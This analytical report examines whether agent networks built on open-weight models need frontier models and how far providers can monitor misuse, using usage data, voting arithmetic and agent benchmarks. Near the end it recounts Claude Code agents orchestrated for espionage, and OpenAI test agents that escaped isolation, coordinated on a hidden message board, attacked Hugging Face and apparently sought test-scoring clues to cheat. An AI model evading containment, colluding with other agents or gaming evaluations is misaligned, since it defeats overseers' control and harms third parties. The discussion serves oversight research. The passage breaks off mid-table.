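Reports of the share for US companies also conflict. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models had a 63% share in the first week of July, but CNBC's highest weekly figure was 46%. Global Times attributes to CNBC a Chinese share of 6 to 13% in February, when the series for US companies was already above 30%. The figures may cover different sets of customers. The upward trend is clear enough, but I would put little weight on any single percentage.

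The traffic that OpenRouter doesn't handle is a bigger problem. Yicai Global notes that the data exclude the model companies' own APIs, cloud platforms, consumer apps and models that companies run on their own machines. *State of AI*, a blog post by Aubakirova and Midha (2025) announcing the study of the same name, reports that OpenRouter processed about 1 trillion tokens a day in late 2025, while OpenAI's API alone averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October. If a third of OpenRouter's tokens went to open-weight models, adding only OpenAI's direct traffic would cut that share to about 3.5%. Including Anthropic's and Google's direct customers would lower it further. Including DeepSeek's own API and models on private machines would raise it by an amount that can't be measured from router data.

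OpenRouter has grown almost thirtyfold since then, so the correction would be smaller today unless OpenAI's API has grown as fast. But OpenRouter's customers are still unrepresentative, since people who sign up with a router are often looking for the best price. Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, an analysis of a year of OpenRouter data, found that OpenAI never ranked first there, and suggests that OpenAI's customers mostly use the company's own API. It also found that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of traffic, so they don't explain the Chinese lead.

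Because total usage is growing, a company's share can also fall while its volume rises. CodeSOTA's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026), an unofficial analysis, found that Anthropic's share of tokens fell from about 25% to 12% in the year to April 2026, while the number of tokens it processed rose more than fivefold.

The Chinese share is also a poor measure of how much usage falls outside regulation. Some Chinese models are closed, and some open-weight models are American or European. The AI Act applies to Chinese developers that supply the EU. Every request in these figures passed through OpenRouter, which could have refused it.

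### The same traffic in dollars

Measured by spending, the American laboratories are still far ahead, mostly because their tokens cost more. ITPro's *Open weight models are closing the capability gap with frontier models* gives prices collected by the consultancy Juniper Research. DeepSeek charged $0.14 per million input tokens for its V4 Flash model, and OpenAI charged $5.00 for GPT-5.5, about 35 times as much. A company that sent a million input tokens to each model would pay $5.14, and 97% of that would go to OpenAI even though the company split its tokens equally between the two.

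The gap had narrowed by October 2026. The Dong-A Ilbo reported input prices of $0.15 for DeepSeek's cheapest service, $2 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $4 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, OpenAI would receive 93% of the money if it split tokens evenly with DeepSeek, and Anthropic would receive 96% if it did the same. Output costs more than input, so the actual shares also depend on how much output each model produces.

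Real traffic shows a milder version of the same pattern. Vercel, which hosts web applications, also runs a gateway to many models. According to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026), open-weight models processed 36% of the gateway's tokens in July 2026 for under 9% of the spending, while Anthropic processed 30% of the tokens for 65% of the spending. In coding, the largest use by tokens, DeepSeek processed nearly a third of the tokens, and Anthropic received more than four-fifths of the spending. CodeSOTA estimates a similar split on OpenRouter in April, with Anthropic processing 12.3% of the tokens and receiving 45.8% of the spending.

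Vercel values every request at the published list price, even when the customer gets a discount. According to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026), its open-weight share counts only four laboratories that serve their own models. This leaves out open models from anyone else, so the 36% figure is probably too low.

The spending figures are some evidence that customers need frontier models. Switching models on Vercel's gateway takes one line of code, yet Anthropic's customers keep paying more than four times the average price of other companies' tokens. Vercel concludes that they are paying for work the cheap models can't do. That inference is reasonable because these customers do compare models. Among thousands of teams with substantial traffic in both June and July, three-quarters changed at least a tenth of their mix of models in a month.

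But some of them may be paying for reliability, or may not have tested a cheaper model on their hardest work. The startup Lindy moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek in June 2026, according to 许's *便宜又能打！美国企业越来越爱用中国AI*, a Chinese-language account of CNBC's report. The same article reports that Claude and ChatGPT are still the most used models on LaunchLemonade, an agent platform for regulated industries, though one Chinese model has reached the top five. In any case, what a company will pay for good software is weak evidence of which model an attacker would need.

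### Which model does the planning?

All of these measures add up calls without recording what each call was for. In the financial example, Agent A plans the work and assembles the summary, while B, C and D search, parse and calculate. Suppose A runs on GPT-5.5 and the others on DeepSeek V4 Flash. Agent A reads 20,000 tokens to write the plan and 26,000 to assemble the summary. Each of the others starts with 10,000 tokens of context and gains 2,000 at each of 20 steps. An agent normally rereads its whole context at every step, so B, C and D each read 580,000 tokens, or 1.74 million together.

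Counting only what the models read, GPT-5.5 handles 2.6% of the tokens but accounts for 23 of the 47 cents spent at Juniper's prices, or nearly half. Providers often discount text that a model has already read, which would make GPT-5.5's share of the cost larger. The network looks almost independent of OpenAI when measured by tokens and half dependent when measured by spending, but it is wholly dependent if no cheaper model can write a good enough plan.

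Now suppose that one of the DeepSeek agents writes the plan, and GPT-5.5 only proofreads two drafts. The token counts and the bill could be almost the same, but the operator could drop GPT-5.5 and lose very little. Neither a router's market shares nor a lab's revenue would distinguish the two networks.

Of the sources here, Pan and colleagues come closest to recording which model does which job. One of the 20 teams they studied, whose agent helps software engineers triage incidents, sends simple subtasks to smaller models and complex reasoning to more powerful ones. This is consistent with a frontier model directing cheaper ones, but it is a single case, the team did it to save money, and the model that handles the hard reasoning may not plan the work.

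Vercel's *AI Gateway production index* reports that high-volume workloads use more than 30 distinct models on average, and Vercel attributes 59% of all tokens on its gateway to agentic work. These figures show how common mixing models has become, but not which models do the planning. A workload can use 30 models because 30 agents cooperate, or because a company sends each customer's question to whichever model is cheapest that day.

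Router companies could probably find out more. If every call in a network goes through one router, its logs contain the order of the calls and the model that answered each one. An orchestrator usually makes the first and last calls, so an analyst could often guess which model does the planning. A laboratory that receives only some of the calls could not make that guess. The operator's own logs would be better still, because they can label each call with the agent's role. Even those logs would not show whether the network needed the model it used for planning.

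The operators who matter most to the dispute run downloaded models on private hardware. They are also the hardest to sample, because they send nothing through a router and have no product page for a researcher to read. The nearest example in these studies is the team that ran its own fine-tuned model on company GPUs for infrastructure maintenance.

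## Does a network's ability come from its strongest model?

A network's ability does not always come from its strongest model. Networks of small models can outdo any single model at long jobs made of simple steps, if the network can check each step or settle it by a vote. They do much worse when the job depends on a hard step that small models never get right. Experiments support both claims, but nearly all of them used harmless tasks, and some of the networks that seemed inexpensive to run included a frontier model.

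### How a group can beat its members

The most obvious gain comes from dividing the work. Agents can work on separate parts at the same time, and each reads only what it needs for its part. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that dividing the work also makes each step more reliable, because a model's output gets worse as earlier text accumulates in its context.

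Even when a job is divided, a single mistake can still ruin it. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, and one error ruins the result, the whole job succeeds with probability p^n. Over 50 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes the job about 61% of the time, compared with about 8% for a model that gets 95% right. A small difference in accuracy per step becomes a large difference in success over a long task, which is a good argument for Dependence (the condition that a network's dangerous ability comes from frontier models).

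Repeated attempts can shrink the gap between the two models. If each attempt is right with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts is right is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The network also needs a checker, such as a test suite or another agent, to identify the right attempt. If the 95% model has a perfect checker and one retry per step, a step fails only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time. Its chance of finishing 50 steps rises from 8% to about 88%, compared with 61% for the better model without a checker. With the same checker and retry, the better model would finish more than 99% of the time, but the gap between the two would still shrink from 53 percentage points to 11.

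Voting can work without a checker. In Meyerson and colleagues' version, the network repeats the same question until one answer leads by k votes. If each call is right with probability p and the right answer competes with a single wrong one, the right answer wins with probability p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k). With p at 95% and a lead of three votes, each step is right 99.985% of the time and takes a little over three calls on average. All fifty steps of a fifty-step task are then right about 99% of the time.

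Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, so it can't give a network an insight that most of its members lack. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 60%, polling it until one answer leads by three votes lowers its success rate to 23%.

A network can also route each task to whichever member is best at it. Suppose one model solves 90% of programming tasks and 50% of legal ones, and another does the reverse. On an even mix of the two kinds of task, each model scores 70% alone, and a perfect router would score 90%. If one model is best at both, routing can save money but adds no ability.

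### Bad checkers and shared mistakes

These calculations assume that errors are independent and that the checker is perfect. The table shows what happens to the 50-step job when one of those assumptions fails. Every row after the first uses the 95% model.

| How the network runs each step | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% model, one attempt | 99% | 61% |
| 95% model, one attempt | 95% | 8% |
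| One retry, perfect checker | 99.75% | 88% |
| One retry, checker misses one error in five | 98.8% | 55% |
| One retry, checker misses half of all errors | 97.4% | 26% |
| One retry, perfect checker, but the model always fails one step in a hundred | 98.8% | 56% |
| Vote with a lead of three, independent errors | 99.985% | 99% |

A strong model keeps much of its advantage when the checker is flawed, because more attempts do not make up for the checker's errors. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the checker accepts every right answer and a share f of the wrong ones, the first accepted answer is right with probability p / (p + (1 − p)f), however many attempts the network makes. On a hard task that a weak model solves 10% of the time and a strong model 60%, 20 attempts with a perfect checker would give the weak model an 88% chance of success. With a checker that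 accepts one in ten wrong answers, the weak model can never get above 53%, while the strong model reaches 94%.

Recurring errors are just as damaging. In the second-to-last row of the table, the average error rate is still 5%, but on one step in a hundred the model fails on every attempt. Retries then can't raise the chance of completing all 50 steps above 61%. Voting among copies does even worse, because they all give the same wrong answer. A model from another developer may get that step right, which is the best technical reason to mix models.

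### A million steps with a small model

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Twenty disks take at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models usually solved the puzzle with five or six disks and almost never with more.

In their system, MAKER, each agent makes one move. Its prompt contains a strategy for the puzzle, the current position and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. For every move, the system called GPT-4.1 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, at least three times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The network solved the puzzle without an error. If each call is wrong one time in a thousand, the voting formula gives a 99.9% chance of an error-free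 solution, while a single call per move would give almost no chance.

Shared mistakes were manageable. In two test runs over the same 10,000 positions, no position produced an error both times. In the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, mostly when the system accepted rambling answers or repaired badly formatted ones. Discarding these answers reduced the problem, though one move still took 18 rounds.

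This network had no frontier model, yet the group did something none of its members could do alone, which counts against Dependence. The work also suggests that open-weight models would be enough, because Meyerson and colleagues projected the lowest cost for gpt-oss-20B, which anyone can download. They ran GPT-4.1 mini instead because OpenAI's API was more reliable than the API from the open model's host, so the open-weight version remains a projection.

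But the prompt gave the agents the strategy for solving the puzzle, and the researchers had decided in advance what counted as a step. They did this to separate carrying out instructions from having ideas. A program of a few lines can also solve the puzzle. The result therefore applies to known procedures whose steps a small model usually gets right. That would include somebody following a complete recipe for an attack, but not somebody who needs the network to invent one.

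### What small open models can do alone

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) tested how often small models get a step right and whether they ever get the planning right. It compared GPT-5 with 16 open-weight models of 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, on 30 tasks written for the study in six tiers of increasing difficulty. Every model had the same instructions and the same eight tools for searching and comparing records in a small artificial database. A run passed only if the answer was right and the model had used the tools properly. The study scored 16,542 runs.

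The best open-weight model overall, Google's Gemma 4 26B, scored 60.0%, and GPT-5 scored 59.6%. The researchers had decided beforehand to call two models equivalent if they could rule out a difference of more than ten points, and these two met that criterion. The tiers appear to differ more than these two models do.

| What the tasks require | Step limit | Gemma 4 26B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions without tools | 1 | 100% | 80.0% |
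| One tool call | 2 | 100% | 97.8% |
| Two tool calls, the second using the result of the first | 4 | 73.3% | 82.2% |
| Choosing what to do from an intermediate result | 6 | 53.3% | 51.1% |
| Combining sources that conflict | 8 | 40.0% | 42.2% |
| Long-horizon planning under lasting constraints | 10 | 0% | 10.2% |

The overall tie is partly due to how one task was scored. GPT-5 failed nine of its 45 runs in the easiest tier, all on a task where it paraphrased a passage in technical terms that the automatic marker did not recognise. The researchers defend the marking because smaller models passed the task. Counting those nine runs as passes would raise GPT-5 to about 63%, still close to Gemma's score.

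The long-horizon tier supports Dependence only weakly. GPT-5's lead over Gemma there is probably real, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 18 points. But Ministral 3 8B, also an open model, passed 16% of its long-horizon runs, slightly more than GPT-5. The uncertainty is too large to say which of the two is better, and both fail too often to be relied on.

Routing between the open models might add a few points. If a router sent each tier to the open model that did best on it, the average would be about 65%, against 60% for Gemma alone. That figure is optimistic because it depends on choosing the best model for each tier after seeing the scores, and a real router would also have to work out each task's tier.

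Some of the failures also look fixable. Gemma ran out of steps in 41% of its long-horizon runs and called tools that did not exist in another 36%. An orchestrator could at least reject those calls. On one long-horizon task, Ministral passed none of its five runs, but it passed all five when a sentence was added telling it that it must submit its decision. The same sentence made no difference for the four other models tested with it, including GPT-5. All four models that were told to write a plan before acting did worse.

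These results have three limits. First, GPT-5 dates from August 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much better at long tasks. Second, the hardest tasks allow ten steps in a tidy artificial database, whereas breaking into a company's real, messy network could take hundreds. Third, AgentFloor tests single agents that somebody might combine into a network, not networks themselves. Most of these agents can handle routine tool use, but none can plan reliably.

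### Teams of copies

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison of agent teams with single agents. It covers 260 combinations of nine closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, six sets of tasks and five arrangements. One arrangement was a single agent. The other four were teams, usually with three working agents. The agents in a team worked separately, reported to an orchestrator, debated as equals, or had both an orchestrator and some direct contact with one another. Teams and single agents had the same tools, instructions and total compute budget.

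In the main experiment, every agent in a team ran on the same model, so a team that beat the single agent also beat its best member. The table shows averages across the models.

| Task | Single agent | Best team arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1%, orchestrator |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7%, debate |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4%, debate |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0%, separate work |
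| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1%, orchestrator and direct contact |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6%, orchestrator and direct contact |

Averaged over all tasks and arrangements, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents, but the results differed between tasks. A financial question splits naturally into parts, so one agent can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. Making a diorite wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three actions in a fixed order. The teams assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, though neither job needed a separate agent, and used up the budget on messages.

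Extra agents usually didn't help when no one checked the work. Teams whose agents worked separately succeeded 37% of the time on average, compared with 46.6% for single agents. These teams simply joined their answers together without voting, so the result shows how a network performs when it has many attempts and no way to choose between them. It is not a fair test of repeated attempts.

Kim and colleagues conclude that a team stops helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks. If that is right, teams mostly help weaker models catch up. Their later tests on web research fit this. GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34% alone to 48% in its best team. A team of the weaker model therefore did about as well as the stronger model, whether the stronger one worked alone or in a team. But both are closed models that score the same on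 a general index of ability, and teamwork may not help a much smaller model gain this much ground on a frontier model.

The exact figure of 45% deserves less confidence than the paper gives it. It comes from an estimate of how the benefit of extra agents changes with a single agent's success rate, and that estimate is no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105) once the researchers allow for having only six sets of tasks. The result that remains significant is only that teams tend to succeed on the tasks that single agents succeed on. The rule has some separate support, because it correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the 16 combinations of model and task set that covered software and command-line work.

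For the same task and arrangement, stronger models generally did better, though this result also weakens under the strict check (p = 0.059). This comparison is close to the replacement test that Dependence requires, and it shows ability falling gradually rather than disappearing as the model gets weaker.

The software and command-line tasks are the most similar to hacking, and teams gained nothing on them. But each set had only 20 tasks, so each score has an uncertainty of about 20 points. The computation budget was also tiny, averaging 4,800 tokens of reasoning per attempt. An attacker can use far more, and the extra computation matters most for the repeated attempts that a fixed budget rules out.

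Adding agents brings diminishing returns. Kim and colleagues tested up to nine. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debates between copies of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that when agents built web applications together, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, but token use doesn't measure success. Neither result rules out a useful network of a thousand agents if the job splits into a thousand parts that need no discussion.

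### Does the planner or the worker need to be strong?

When a network mixes models, how much its ability depends on the frontier model can vary with that model's role, and the planner may not matter most. Kim and colleagues varied whether the strong or the weak model did the planning in web research, pairing GPT-5 with GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Claude Sonnet 3.7.

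| Family | Strong orchestrator, weak workers | Weak orchestrator, strong workers | Strong models throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 19% | 21% | 34% |
| Google | 18% | 23% | 37% |
| Anthropic | 37% | 42% | 43% |

In all three families, the strong model was more useful as a worker than as the orchestrator, but the differences were only two to five points on about 100 tasks, so they could easily be chance. The table is better evidence against the idea that a strong planner can make up for weak workers, because the OpenAI and Google teams scored much lower with a weak model in either role. The Anthropic results are less clear. A chart in the same paper puts the all-strong Claude team at 32%, not 43%, which would be lower than the score of the mixed team with strong workers.

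Weak members hurt debating teams less. A team of one GPT-5 and two GPT-5 nanos scored 51%, and a team of three GPT-5s scored 50%. So GPT-5 nanos could replace two of the three GPT-5s without lowering the score. Comparing the mixed team with a team of three GPT-5 nanos would show whether they could replace the third as well. Kim and colleagues attribute most of the mixed teams' gains to the stronger model.

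In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, the 8-billion-parameter Orchestrator, to direct larger ones. At each step it can search the web, run code, or query another model, such as GPT-5, GPT-5 mini or one of several open-weight models. In training, the researchers rewarded it for solving the task, keeping cost and delay down, and respecting a user's preferences among tools.

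On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, Orchestrator scored 37.1% to GPT-5's 35.1% and was 2.5 times as efficient. On two other benchmarks, one of tool use and one of factual questions, it beat GPT-5 by a wider margin at about 30% of the cost. The training mattered, because an untrained 8-billion-parameter model in the same role relied heavily on GPT-5.

This group beat its best member, GPT-5, which is itself a frontier model. On the tool-use benchmark, Orchestrator, a small model, called GPT-5 in about 40% of its steps. It had also relied on GPT-5 during training, when GPT-5 judged whether answers were right. If OpenAI had cut off access, Orchestrator would have had to use the other models on its list. The comparison can't show how well it would have performed with only those models, because GPT-5 was available to both sides.

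This result only partly supports the view that oversight of frontier models covers what agent networks can do. A small model can direct a network well, so a frontier provider can't count on controlling the planner. But the same network still sent many of its steps to a frontier model, whose provider can refuse them.

### Extra computation and better scaffolds

A weaker model can also improve its results by doing more work on each answer. Goemans and colleagues cite two open-weight models as examples. Qwen3-4B, which has only 4 billion parameters, performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini by using a method called recursive self-aggregation. The method repeatedly combines several of the model's own attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

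Neither example includes a frontier model. The Qwen result is closer to a network, because the method uses many attempts by copies of one model, and together they did better than the model does in a single attempt. The gain is large for such a small model, but o3-mini was already some way behind the frontier by late 2025, so the small model caught up with a good model rather than one of the best. Goemans and colleagues themselves say that extra computation can replace training only within limits.

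They also say that simple additions such as basic tools help less as models improve, but that complicated systems with many agents and tools can help strong models more than weak ones. If so, adding the same complicated system to a frontier model and a small open one would widen the gap between them.

Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, found some evidence for this. They tested single agents on long healthcare tasks, such as getting an insurer to approve a treatment in advance, in a simulation with 20 applications and 87 tools. They added an operating procedure of about 5,200 characters to the start of the agent's instructions. Weaker open models did not reliably improve with it, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 went from completing 24% of the insurance approvals to 40%.

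The model's ability seems to have mattered more than who can download it. With the same procedure, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi 2.7-code each rose from 12% to 32% on the same kind of task. Johnson and Naimi count Moonshot's Kimi among the open models. Some of the strongest models hardly gained. The samples were also small. Opus 4.8, for example, improved from six completed cases out of 25 to ten. One sentence telling the agent to check that its changes had been saved helped the weaker models more than the full procedure did, raising the number of completed tasks from two out of 20 to four.

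That contrast fits the arithmetic of adding checkers. Weak models benefit from a quick check on a simple step. A long procedure gives them more instructions to follow, and they may have little capacity to spare.

### Tasks for which Dependence holds

None of these experiments ran a network made only of open-weight models on a dangerous task, which would be the most direct test. Still, their results are fairly consistent about which features of a task matter.

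A network does not depend on a frontier model for long procedures that somebody already knows, if small models usually get each step right and the network can check or vote on the steps. MAKER is the clearest example. Networks also seem to depend only weakly on a frontier model for work that splits into separate parts, such as reading thousands of documents, where teams of weaker models gained the most. Removing the frontier model from networks like these might make them slower or less accurate, but it would not stop them.

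Tasks with a hard step and a good checker fall in between, and the answer depends on whether a small model ever succeeds. To have a 90% chance of at least one success, a network needs 22 attempts if each has a 10% chance, about 230 if each has a 1% chance, and about 2,300 if each has a 0.1% chance. At the 35-fold difference in input price between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, 230 attempts with the cheap model cost about as much as seven with the expensive one. An ordinary business would pay for the better model, but someone OpenAI had refused would probably pay for the 230 attempts. If the small model's chance is zero, no number of attempts will help. Gemma had no passes in the long-horizon tier of AgentFloor, so its chance there may be zero, or it may be too low for that test to detect.

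It is most plausible that a network depends on its strongest model for long plans in which each step builds on the last and mistakes show up late. Retrying requires a way to check the result, voting requires the majority to be right, and dividing the work requires separate parts. These tasks mostly lack all three. Even then, the strong model need not be closed, and how soon an open-weight model could fill that role is a separate question.

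A single crime can involve more than one of these kinds of task. An attacker searching for a software flaw can test each attempt on a private copy of the program, where the exploit either works or doesn't and nobody else notices the failures. This test is a nearly perfect checker, so Dependence is weak as soon as small models succeed occasionally. Once inside a company's network, the attacker has to plan over many steps, and a failed attempt may alert the defenders. Retries are then much riskier, so a stronger model helps more. Trial and error would work even less well for developing a biological weapon, because the checker is a laboratory experiment that can take weeks and may give a misleading result.

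## Can a provider foresee or see what a network does with its model?

A provider can foresee part of what an agent network will do with its model and can often notice misuse as it happens. But in the two best-documented cases, agents broke into other organisations' computers before the provider stopped them. Anthropic was monitoring its customers' accounts in one case, and OpenAI was running every agent itself in the other.

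### Why tests before release can come out too low

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, argue that a developer's pre-release tests will increasingly understate what people can later do with a model. They describe three kinds of "non-model gain", or improvement that does not come from a better base model.

Inference gain comes from spending more computation when the model is in use, on longer reasoning or more attempts. Testers can miss it simply because they run too few trials. If a model fails a dangerous task 100 times in a row, testers can rule out, with 95% confidence, only success rates above about 3%. At a 3% rate, a user who makes another 100 attempts and can tell when one works has a 95% chance of succeeding. If the testers and the user each make 1,000 or 10,000 attempts, the highest rate the testers can't rule out is lower, but the user's chance of succeeding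 at that rate is still about 95%. Testers who rely on repeated trials therefore have to run about as many as the most persistent user they are worried about, for every dangerous task and every promising scaffold.

Systems gain comes from what people add to a trained model, such as tools, elaborate prompts, narrow fine-tuning or a team of other agents. A few products built on frontier models extend what the best models can do, though most do not. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, a Google system that combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. They describe it as the first language-model agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw. Google built Big Sleep itself, so a developer can find such gains. But outsiders have built systems for the same purpose, some of them with few resources, and anyone can copy a scaffold once its design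 is public. Users can also keep searching for good scaffolds for as long as the model is available, whereas the developer has to search before release.

Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data, government expertise or specialised hardware. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in training compute would have. Testers cannot measure the effect of data they are not allowed to see. But few organisations hold such assets, and most of the examples in the paper belong to governments, so asset gain matters less for a criminal's network than the other two gains.

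A planned agent network is a case of systems gain. Goemans and colleagues use a separate term, diffusion effects, for what happens when many deployed agents interact in a network that nobody planned. They think these effects could produce a collective ability that no test of the model would predict.

### How far better testing could help

They propose, among other things, that developers test what an actor with given resources could get out of a model in a given time, rather than what the model can do. That makes the statistical problem manageable, because testers can choose a budget, such as a criminal group's, and match it. The testers would still not know what a state could do with a hundred times that budget. Signatories of the Code of Practice already make a similar commitment, to match the skill of likely misusers.

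Developers could also test with other companies, government institutes and national security agencies, some of which hold the restricted assets. After release, they could watch public leaderboards and sites such as GitHub for new scaffolds, and retest the model when one appears.

Forecasting could fill some of the remaining gaps better than others. Performance tends to improve fairly regularly with computation, so Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for inference gain. Gains from scaffolds are harder to extrapolate. They say it is difficult to measure even the present level of restricted assets and diffusion effects. So forecasting is weakest for networks that nobody has planned.

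If the base model still limits what scaffolds can achieve, as the earlier objection holds, a developer could look for that limit, add a margin for error and decide about release on that basis. The reply from Goemans and colleagues is about how many people can cause harm, and does not show that testers would fail to find the limit. Their claim that complicated systems help strong models most answers the objection better. If that claim is right, the gap between the test result and the limit grows with each new model, so a margin that was generous for one model may be too small for the next.

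### What a provider's logs contain

A provider that rents out a model can record what goes into it and what comes out. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) shows some of what a provider can infer from these records. Anthropic concluded from the volume and timing of requests that its model Claude was doing 80 to 90% of the tactical work in the operation. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote, which suggested that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to a human reader.

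The record also includes whatever other agents send to the model, even if they run on another company's model. It does not include how those agents produced their messages or what happens to the model's answer. Suppose a retailer's agent orders stock from a manufacturer's agent, which books transport through a haulier's agent, and each runs on a different provider's model. If the goods go to the wrong city, the manufacturer's provider may have both the order and the booking. The other two providers each have only one of the two.

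*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, sorts agent networks by how much governance the agents share. If one organisation runs every agent, it can inspect and stop them all. If several organisations work under agreed rules, each controls only its own agents. On the open internet there is no central authority, and an agent may deal with unknown parties. An organisation that deploys agents loses some of its ability to see and correct failures at each step from the first arrangement to the last.

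A model provider may see less of a network inside one company than of one on the open internet. A company might run all its own agents on three providers' models, so that it sees everything and each provider sees only part. On the open internet, strangers' agents might all run on one provider's model, and that provider would have records of every side of the exchange, which none of its customers would have. This is realistic, since nearly all of the products in the AI Agent Index rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, and it favours the view that oversight of frontier models already covers what agent networks can do. The provider would still have to connect records from customers who appear unrelated.

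The records can be hard to interpret even when they are available. Reid and colleagues point out that investigators may have to reconstruct a chain of actions, and that some failures have no single faulty step. A failure can also spread through a group of agents faster than a person can intervene.

Networks that cross organisations still seem to be uncommon in ordinary business. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that, as of mid-2026, few deliberately connected their agents to one another. Customer-facing systems often had only one agent active at a time. Coding tools were the main exception, because they start several worker agents at once. These consultations provide little evidence about criminals, who can connect agents without compliance approval.

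Deliberate harm is harder to recognise. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) warns that agents can divide harmful work into parts that each look harmless, and that their coordination can be indistinguishable from ordinary interaction even to somebody who reads every message. The paper sets out to describe threats that are possible but not yet widely observed, and the OpenAI agents of July 2026 were much more explicit about what they were doing.

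Monitors can also block legitimate work, such as a victim's analysis of an attack, which contains much of the same text as the attack itself. According to the news site The Record, Hugging Face's security team tried to use frontier models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attack events after the July breach, but the models' safety filters blocked the analysis.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

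In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected an espionage operation by a group that it believes, with high confidence, was sponsored by the Chinese state. Human operators had set up groups of instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as an agent network of orchestrators and workers. The network targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. At its peak, it made thousands of requests, often several per second. In a post on the case, Anthropic estimated that humans had to make perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

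Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In some of these, the agents had already extracted data, and there is evidence that the operators passed their access to other teams, neither of which the bans could reverse.

The report gives no start date for the operation, so nobody outside Anthropic can work out how long detection took. It also doesn't specify how many of the intrusions came before Anthropic first noticed something, or how many came during the ten days when some accounts stayed open.

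This is still the best public evidence that a provider can notice a dangerous network among its customers. Anthropic noticed the network, could identify many of the targets from its own records, and could cut off the network's access to its model. But Anthropic can't be credited with every failed intrusion, because Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, and the targets had their own defences.

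The case was also easy in some respects. As far as Anthropic could tell, the agents all ran on Claude, and Anthropic attributes the detection to how sustained the attack was. A provider might not notice a small operation, or one in which its model played a minor part. Anthropic cautions that it can see only how people use Claude.

Later figures show that Anthropic has detected misuse repeatedly. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. According to *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, a commentary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, 67.3% of the accounts had used AI to write malware, and 6.5%, or about 54 accounts, had used it to move around inside networks they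 had already entered. Anthropic concluded that high-risk actors now stand out more for how they orchestrate AI than for their technical skill, and it updated its detection accordingly.

But a count of banned accounts cannot show what share of misuse a provider catches, because nobody knows how many accounts it missed. Mishcon de Reya adds that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid Anthropic's monitoring. If so, the accounts Anthropic catches will tend to belong to less careful people. Anthropic's next report covered misuse up to August 2026. According to CyberScoop, the cases in it included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations.

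### A network inside OpenAI

The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 came from an OpenAI test, not from a malicious operator. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and had launched tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate on an improvised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thinks they were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored, so that they could cheat.

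OpenAI controlled the models, the computers and the test, and it could read the agents' reasoning. No provider will have a better view of a customer's network than OpenAI had of these agents. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, published that August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team noticed message-board activity and unauthorised internet access in training runs | In early July, the leaders of incident response still did not know about the message board |
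| 27 June | A security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
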